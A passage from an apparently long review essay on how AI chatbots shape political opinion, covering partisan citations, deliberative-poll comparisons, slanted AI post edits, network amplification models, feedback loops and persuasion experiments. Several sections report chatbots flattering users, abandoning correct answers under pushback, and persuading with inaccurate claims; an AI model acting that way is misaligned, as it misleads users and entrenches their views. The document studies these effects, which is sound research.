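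NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that a cited site was partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts say the left-leaning sites posted much more often, which may explain the gap more than any political bias in the chatbots does.

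Voters will see such sites much less often than 48.2% of the time, because NewsGuard built its questions around subjects the sites had covered. The ranking of the chatbots is also uncertain because the samples are small. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 of 24 (29.2%). Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells reliability labels, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

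In at least one case, a citation seems to have helped a candidate, though a citation doesn't necessarily slant the answer. For NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

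This slant could reverse quickly. If the side that publishes more gets cited more, the advantage could shift from the left in 2026 to the right in 2028, and two equally active sides might roughly cancel out. It also isn't clear that chatbots are worse than search engines in this respect. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search results and cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at broadly similar rates.

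### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often adjust their answers to the person asking. Researchers at University College London tested 15 models on climate science for UNESCO. The models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. Wynes's team found that even when users did not argue, chatbots were about four times more likely to recommend an electric car to someone who said their old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative.

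These findings are about models, and a user who hears her own opinion repeated might not change. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on people in three experiments with more than 3,000 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. People who briefly discussed a political topic with a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while those whose chatbot challenged them became less extreme and less certain. Participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the one that disagreed with them as highly biased.

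Rathje and colleagues attributed the more extreme views to the one-sided facts the chatbot presented. Its praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So mirroring seems to work through emphasis framing too, with the emphasis chosen to suit each user.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied personal quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. If political conversations work the same way, the people whose opinions harden most would also return to the model most often.

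Other experiments, including *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, have not found this hardening. When Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to support whatever each user already believed, users' beliefs changed no differently than with ordinary GPT-4o (*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*).

The British result is weak evidence about extremity, however, because Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured whether people could tell true statements from false ones. Their separate measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the middle of the scale, so it would have missed someone who went from 6 to 7 out of 7. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that argued persuasively for a randomly chosen side, and found no extra effect from it either. Because the side was random, pushes in opposite directions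 could have cancelled out in the average.

Companies could also sell partisan chatbots that mirror their customers' politics. In *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, Axios (2025) predicted that AI makers would do this for customers on the left and right, because no neutral answer would please everyone. Each product would give its users a shared slant, but the public would split between products much as television audiences do. Grok and Arya leaned left in the Washington Post's test, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet or is harder than Axios expected.

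### Learning facts from a chatbot

The hopeful possibility is that chatbots mostly push people toward beliefs the evidence supports. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, first surveyed 2,499 people just after the British election of July 2024. They found that about 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks.

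They then had 1,147 other people research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants rated true and false statements about all four topics on a scale from 1 to 7. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by similar amounts in both groups. The chatbot users finished slightly faster, averaging about 18 minutes compared with 20.

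The study suggests that the two methods are about equally good, but it does not show that they are equivalent. In the researchers' statistical model, the benefit of research was 0.26 and the extra benefit of using a chatbot was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). They had decided beforehand to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing equivalence normally requires the whole interval to fit inside that range, but this one extends beyond it on both sides, so a chatbot might be modestly better or worse.

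Researching these topics also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The effect size was 0.23, nearly as large as the gain in knowledge, and was again about the same for chatbots and search engines. The facts on these topics may have favoured progressive positions, or the web may lean left and both tools reflect it. Either way, someone who switches from searching to asking a chatbot may not shift much politically, even if the chatbot has a measurable slant.

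Climate sceptics seem to be harder to persuade. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes an Australian study in which conversations with ChatGPT changed sceptics' views, but the changes were small and inconsistent, and tended to shrink over time.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Checking whether someone has learned a fact is easy, but a question such as whether a country should tax wealth has no agreed answer to check against. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI's influence by comparing it with a process that people already consider fair.

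Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question competing experts. They then ask the same people for their opinions again. The change is an estimate of how public opinion would move if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

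Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects such as energy, taxes, voting and AI. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, so the experiment comes fairly close to ordinary use.

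Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the general political questions ($p=0.02$) and the questions about AI ($p=0.01$), and it did not appear in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others. That similarity is encouraging if the models push opinion in a good direction, but it also means that the shifts among users of different chatbots wouldn't cancel out.

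These $p$-values show that an association this strong would be unlikely by chance, but the direction could still differ on many individual proposals. Half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, which is an unusual subject for a chatbot to give guidance on.

In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations it had grown by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the formula above, $m$ was negative for deliberation among citizens and close to zero for AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason the AI conversations didn't reduce polarization, but they didn't test it. A simpler possibility is that chatbot users, unlike participants in a deliberative poll, don't have to listen to someone from the other party.

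### Whether moving toward expert opinion is harmless

Dan Williams and others welcome chatbots because they bring public opinion closer to expert opinion. But chatbots' answers don't always reflect what experts know. Models in the UNESCO study scored 33.8% on questions about how climate policies work together, when guessing would have scored 33.3%, according to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. People who trust a chatbot because it explains the greenhouse effect well might also trust its answers about carbon taxes, even if those are little better than chance.

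Experts can also be wrong together. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and they took years to accept Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence that a bacterium causes many ulcers. A chatbot trained on the medical writing of 1980 would have repeated the mistake to every patient who asked. Most people who reject a medical consensus are wrong, so a patient does better on average by following it, but that doesn't settle what is best for everyone.

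Suppose 101 people each independently judge a factual question correctly 60% of the time. A majority of them will be right about 98% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel. If all of them instead believe a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is right much more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

The example depends heavily on its assumptions. Real people pick up the same errors from the same newspapers and friends, so a real majority is less reliable than 98%. And if each person independently had only a 40% chance of being right on a technical question, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and the chatbot would be far more reliable. So the case for convergence is good where the public is usually wrong, and weaker where ordinary people each know different things, such as how a new rule affects their trade.

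Questions of value raise a different objection, because experts have no special knowledge of the answers. An economist can estimate that the insurance law adds 30 cents to an order, and a doctor can count the injuries, but neither is specially qualified to say how to weigh the injuries against the price. Chatbots can change people's views on questions of both fact and value. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes a study of GPT-3 in which sceptics disliked the conversation but came away more supportive of the scientific consensus on climate change. Sceptics of the Black Lives Matter movement also became more supportive of it, although experts can't certify support for a political movement as correct.

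A defender of convergence can reply that values depend partly on facts. A person may oppose the insurance law because she thinks riders are rarely hurt, and learning otherwise gives her a good reason to reconsider. *DeliberationBench* strengthens this reply, because its standard is a fair process and doesn't require agreement on the right answer. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose what the briefing materials include, and that an AI may change minds by quite different means even when it moves them in the same direction.

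A deliberative poll changes the minds of a few hundred people, and everyone else can ignore the result. If a chatbot had the same effect on most of the population, fewer uninfluenced people would remain who might notice that it had left something out.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes a dead dogma if nobody challenges it. On that view, a variety of opinions is worth keeping even where the consensus is correct, although it is hard to see what society gains from a false belief about vaccines that leads to a measles outbreak. The data so far don't show variety disappearing. In *DeliberationBench*, the spread of opinions rose slightly after AI conversations, by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, though the difference from the control group was not significant. But ratings are a poor measure of variety in Mill's sense, because two people can rate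 the insurance law at 20 and 80 while weighing the same three considerations, which the same chatbot listed for both.

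## How small biases spread through groups and return to the models

A slanted AI edit can influence people who never use AI, because they read posts by people who do. Simulations suggest that a social network can make a small bias several times larger, but nobody seems to have measured this in a real network. AI-influenced text may also end up in the training data of later models, though the evidence that this narrows people's beliefs is still weak.

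### How AI editing changes a post

Suppose a delivery rider's sister writes, "I guess the insurance law might help a few riders," and clicks "Improve my post". The platform changes this to "Proud to support a law that finally protects our delivery riders!" She likes the energy and publishes it. Her friends assume she firmly supports the law, and some of them think slightly better of it, although she hasn't changed her mind.

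LinkedIn had a button like this for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. To study how such edits affect opinions, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models improve old Twitter posts and turn single-sentence arguments into posts, covering 13 contested topics in all. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers jointly scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of an edit is its score minus the original's.

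Most of the models shifted posts on most topics, generally in the same direction as one another. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that posts supported more after editing, and atheism and the death penalty among those they supported less. One Twitter user joked that wanting a better world must make her ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. A Llama model turned this into a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

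The main analysis leaves out edits that switched a post to the other side, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their views. But the results for two of the models show that such edits were surprisingly common.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
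| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Some of these reversals occur when editing removes a post's sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax in its hashtag. The edited version expressed sincere alarm and ended with a call for climate action. Another post asked scornfully whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 for president, and the edited version praised experience.

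In both examples a hostile post became a friendly one, so part of the bias may be a preference for positive language. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a political lean. Positive language still favours whichever side of a topic is easier to praise, and it might also explain the shift away from executions. But politics also affects the edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it held conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

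The scores are imperfect. The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87% of the Twitter posts, and on only 82% of those about feminism. A score also reflects the classifiers' confidence, so rewriting a muddled post more clearly can make it look more extreme. But this should raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores by similar amounts, so the effect should largely cancel out in a balanced sample. A bigger limitation is that no human judged the edits or decided whether to publish them. Many users would probably accept them, since the British adults in the experiment on AI write-ups seldom changed the text.

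A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it edits other people's posts, with a correlation of .41 across models and topics. The models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked directly, yet tended to shift people's posts against it. An audit that only asks chatbots for their opinions would miss this.

### How a network can enlarge the bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. They extended a model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1, and in every round the following happens:

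1. Each person $j$ expresses a current opinion $x_j$, and the AI changes it to $f(x_j)$.
2. Each reader $i$ averages the edited opinions of the people he or she follows, giving person $j$ the weight $W_{ij}$.
3. The reader combines that average with his or her own innate opinion, which gets the weight $\lambda$.

In symbols,

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

The number $\lambda$ measures stubbornness. At 1, people ignore everyone else, and at 0, they have no anchor of their own. The simplest version of the AI's edit is

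$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

where $m$ is the share of the original opinion that survives and $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. An edit pulls every other opinion toward $\nu$. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra, invisible friend who always holds the opinion $\nu$.

Suppose the average innate opinion of the insurance law is 0.5, with $\lambda=0.3$, $m=0.8$ and $\nu=0.7$. Editing everyone's innate opinion once moves the average to $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.7=0.54$. The one-off bias is therefore 0.04, or 4 points on a 100-point scale.

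Readers give other people's posts a weight of 0.7, so after one round their average opinion has risen by $0.7\times0.04=0.028$. In each later round, a share $m(1-\lambda)=0.56$ of the earlier shift carries over and the AI's edits add another 0.028. The total rises to 0.044, then 0.052, and levels off at about 0.064. This limit is $d/(1-r)$, with $d=0.028$ and $r=0.56$, the same formula as for one reader's repeated contacts with a slanted assistant.

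The general result is

$$\text{final shift}=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}\times\text{one-off bias}$$

In the example, the factor is $0.7/0.44$, or about 1.6. It exceeds 1 only when $m(1-\lambda)>\lambda$, which for $m=0.8$ means $\lambda$ must be below about 0.44. If people are more stubborn than that, the network weakens the bias.

| Stubbornness ($\lambda$) | Amplification factor | Final shift on a 100-point scale |
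| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

This table captures much of the disagreement between the accumulation and limited-effects views. Simon and Altay claim that early loyalties outweigh most messages, which means that $\lambda$ is high, at least for elections. $\lambda$ may well be lower for a law that few people have thought about.

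The network can multiply a bias by a large factor without changing opinion much. The average opinion can never pass the AI's neutral point, so the factor can be largest when each edit is gentle. With $m=0.98$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the factor is 7.6, but the one-off bias is only 0.4 points, so the final shift is about 3 points. With $m=0.8$ and the same $\lambda$, the factor is less than half as large, but opinion moves by almost 13 points.

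The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post, and each person has as much total influence on others as others have on them. A celebrity with a million followers violates the last condition. If only 60% of people use the AI, chosen at random, the final shift in the example falls from 6.4 points to roughly 4.4. People who never use the AI shift too, because they read the posts of those who do.

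### Simulations on real networks

To relax these conditions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a map of who followed whom among about 81,000 Twitter users. They replaced the straight-line edit with the changes that Gemma 3 12B had made to posts on each topic. In the main simulations, 60% of users had the AI edit everything they posted. The researchers ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times.

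On abortion, opinion always moved toward the AI's bias, and moved further when users were less stubborn. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Maps of Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The figure of 8.9 is the maximum from a computer model, and nobody has observed such an effect in people. It is also a ratio, so it can be large because the one-off bias is close to zero. The follower map and the edits are real, but the users' opinions, stubbornness and responses to posts are assumptions. Experiments with small groups have supported Friedkin and Johnsen's original model, but not the AI extension. A round doesn't correspond to any number of days, so the simulation can't show whether the shift would take a month or ten years.

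Unlike the simulated friends, real ones might discount the enthusiasm. Someone who knows the rider's sister may notice that she doesn't talk like that, and if everybody's posts become equally enthusiastic, readers may learn to subtract some of it. But in the simulation, an edit doesn't change the user's own opinion, whereas the co-writing experiments found that writers themselves move toward an assistant's position. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the simulated one, and only an experiment on a working platform would show which.

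### The slant in Grok's explanations

AI can also influence how people read a post by explaining it, without editing the text. On X, readers can click "Explain this post" to get background from Grok. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it and test each part.

Researchers chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and asked Grok to explain each one five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 judged whether each claim was for abortion, against it or neutral. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice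 ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

The instructions contain four guidelines on content. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that most of the slant depended on the third: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) This guideline widened the gap by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, Grok's explanations had no statistically significant slant.

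This case has features of both latent and prompted bias. The slant comes from an instruction, but the instruction doesn't mention abortion, and possibly nobody at X intended a pro-life result. Presumably Grok's training links "challenging mainstream narratives" with conservative positions on this subject. The editing models had the opposite slant and made posts more favourable to abortion. A platform that used both tools could therefore influence writers and readers in opposite directions.

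The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016, though all of them were still on X. It measured what Grok wrote, not what readers believed afterwards. Even so, it traces the cause of a slant unusually well. Camargo proved that an auditor can't identify the source of a slant from the output alone, and this team could identify it only because X had published its instructions.

### When AI-influenced text trains the next model

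In the network model, the AI never changes, but companies regularly train new models, partly on recent text and users' reactions to earlier answers. If AI has already influenced that material, new models could pick up the slant of earlier ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually leave people confident in false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

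Their mathematical model describes how the same evidence gets counted twice. For example, 100 users and one AI might be trying to estimate how many delivery riders get hurt each year. Each user keeps an imperfect count. The AI pools everyone's estimates and reports the result, which each user combines with their own estimate. The users treat the AI's figure as independent evidence, although it already includes their estimates. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

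Let $N$ be the number of participants including the AI, $a$ the trust that the AI places in each user, and $b$ the trust that each user places in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating somebody's belief as no less reliable than one's own. Whenever confidence travels from the users to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

$$(N-1)\,a\,b$$

If this product is 0.9, the echo of the first estimates shrinks to about half a percent of its original strength after 50 trips, and new evidence gradually leads everyone to the truth. If the product is 1.1, the echo grows about 117-fold over the same 50 trips. New evidence arrives at a constant rate, too slowly to outweigh the echo, so the early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the exact truth when the product is above 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product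 above 1.

The total weight that training gives to users matters more for lock-in than their number. With 100 million users, trust of just over 0.0001 would be enough for lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less than a single friend. If all users together counted for no more than one fully trusted person, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

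The proof also doesn't show that the final belief is badly wrong. Pooling 100 independent counts removes most of their random errors, so the group might settle on 310 injuries when the truth is 300. The danger is much greater if the users begin with a shared mistake, which pooling can't remove.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions taken from Reddit, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's beliefs and reported back. The simulated people moved toward one end of the scale on all four topics. This shows that the loop can work in conditions that favour it, but the simulated people were all the same model, were instructed how far to trust the authority, and were given no new facts.

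Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave free access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Users' messages counted as diverse if two concepts chosen at random from them usually lay far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

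If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also expected diversity to turn downward whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure it did after all three switches they could test. They then followed the heaviest users individually to check that the change didn't just reflect new people arriving. All six measures of diversity pointed downward, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

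Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped. A new version of the model might attract more requests of some kinds because it answers them better, even if it learned nothing from users' earlier beliefs. Messages to a chatbot also show what people want help with, which may differ from what they believe. For example, someone who asks for ten essays on one religious topic may be a teacher.

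In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models lose rare material when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Other researchers have found that keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent this. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a model by Andrew Peterson in which people could suffer a similar loss. If AI leaves out ideas far from the average and people rely on it to learn, their knowledge shrinks to a narrow part of the truth.

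### AI vocabulary in human speech

The loop works only if people absorb something from AI and pass it on. The best evidence that they do concerns single words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did, and the word soon became common in scientific writing. This is weak evidence that people absorbed the word, since researchers may have pasted in text that ChatGPT wrote. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes.

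Researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage trends for other words whose popularity had previously followed the same path. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common.

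Use of "delve" later fell below the expected level, around the time people began to joke that it was a sign of AI writing. Other words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase", stayed popular. People can apparently drop a habit once they recognise its source, but they recognised it in only a few cases.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if it had used the alternative. This shows that the chatbot caused the change, but not that the change lasted beyond a few minutes. People also pick up words from human partners, so the effect doesn't depend on any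 ability unique to AI.

Saying "mug" doesn't commit anyone to an opinion. The finding would matter more for framing if people picked up words like "burden" or "safeguard" as easily when talking about a law, but neither study tested such words. A loaded word might spread less easily because people who disagree with the view it expresses have a reason to avoid it.

### Whether people are writing and thinking alike

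In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that AI is making perspectives and reasoning more uniform, as well as language. A language model learns to predict likely words, so it favours common expressions over rare ones. Its training text over-represents English speakers and wealthy countries, and post-training can reduce variety further. Millions of people then write and think with help from the same few systems, and their writing can influence how others write.

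Experiments support the part of this argument about writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises findings that writers who used ideas from a model produced better short stories, but the stories were more alike, and that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with one kind of model. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that styles converge even when people use models from different companies.

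Heavier use could have a larger effect. In an experiment described in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a model rewrote research abstracts and weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. The loss was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after language models arrived. The paper treats this as an upper bound, because most researchers don't have a model rewrite every abstract from start to finish.

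Evidence that whole websites have become more uniform is less secure. Many studies convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that some versions of this measure mostly track text length. They cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, and with one widely used embedding model, the longer versions scored as much more alike than the shorter ones.

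Liu had made this error in an earlier study of 6 million comments, in which conservatives' comments seemed to become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. The average length of conservatives' comments had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped falling. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained, but it disappeared once they corrected for length. An apparent convergence on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange after ChatGPT's release also turned out to be an effect of length.

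Liu and Shu accept the story experiment's finding, and their criticism doesn't apply to studies that count particular words or features of style. But anyone who claims that AI has already made online discussion uniform now has to rule out a more ordinary explanation.

The link between how people write and how they think is weaker still. Two people can use the same phrases to defend opposite opinions, and someone who accepts an AI's sentence may keep thinking in their own terms. Hewitt and colleagues found no narrowing of opinions after people discussed policies with AI models, but the participants' ratings couldn't be used to tell whether their reasons had become more alike. Researchers could test that by also asking people to list their reasons.

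### Suggestions that keep opponents talking

AI-written messages can also affect who talks to whom. The network model doesn't include this effect, because its users never change whom they follow. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) mainly studies how people choose whom to talk to. In the experiment, 711 Americans discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and they could change groups after every round.

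Some participants got no help, while others saw one of two kinds of messages suggested by GPT-4o. "Individual" suggestions reinforced the participant's own position, even if it was divisive. "Relational" suggestions kept to the participant's position but acknowledged what others in the group thought and looked for common ground.

The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which can range from −1 to 1. It fell by 0.135 with relational suggestions, significantly more than without help. Individual suggestions didn't change it significantly, but they widened the gap between groups' average opinions. People with either kind of help changed groups about as often as people without it, so the difference came from which groups they joined.

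Relational suggestions seem to have worked by making conversations friendlier. Without help, people's messages became less positive when their group disagreed with them more, and relational suggestions largely prevented this. About a quarter of participants who received them never used one, but the heaviest users also sent the most messages, so the friendly tone spread anyway. In a later experiment, participants saw only a written reminder to be cooperative and acknowledge others' points, and segregation didn't fall.

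The discussions lasted 12 minutes in total and took place between strangers who could freely leave a group. Families, workplaces and real social networks are harder to rearrange. The good result also came from a prompt designed to produce it. A tool that only helps users make their own case is closer to the individual version, which widened the gap between groups.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position at any point, so the experiment mostly changed people's connections rather than their positions. It therefore doesn't contradict Tsirtsis and colleagues, in whose formula the average shift depends on stubbornness and the AI's edit, but not on who is connected to whom. Under the formula's assumptions, a friendlier and better-mixed network would bring opponents closer to each other, but the whole group would drift just as far toward the AI's neutral point.

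## Whether more capable AI is more influential

Larger language models are slightly more persuasive than smaller ones, but a model's instructions and its post-training (the further training that shapes how it answers) can matter more. Chatbots instructed to persuade already beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Nobody seems to have tested whether the unrequested slant of an ordinary summary also influences readers more as models improve.

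### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

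To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models (models that anyone can download) the same post-training for ordinary conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, added 1.83 points to the average shift in opinion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). With commercial models included, the figure was 1.59 points, so a model with $C$ units of compute should outperform one with $C_0$ by about

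$$1.59\times\log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

By this formula, 100 times the compute adds only about 3.2 points. Yet a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of apparently the same size. To gain that much from size alone, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times the compute. The later GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

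| Change | Effect before the change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

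For the third and fourth rows, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the predictor scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9 when the predictor chose its replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that a small model can do this alone, because a version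 of GPT-4o chose among the replies Llama wrote.

Personal information about the user added less than half a point. This is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person, at least in a single conversation.

### Facts and accuracy

Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to persuade. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

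Models became less accurate as they offered more facts. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

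Combining the most effective model, instructions and training moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

### The argument that capability matters more

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, put more weight on general ability, concluding that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two experiments, with 19,145 people, covered a $15 minimum wage in the United States and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

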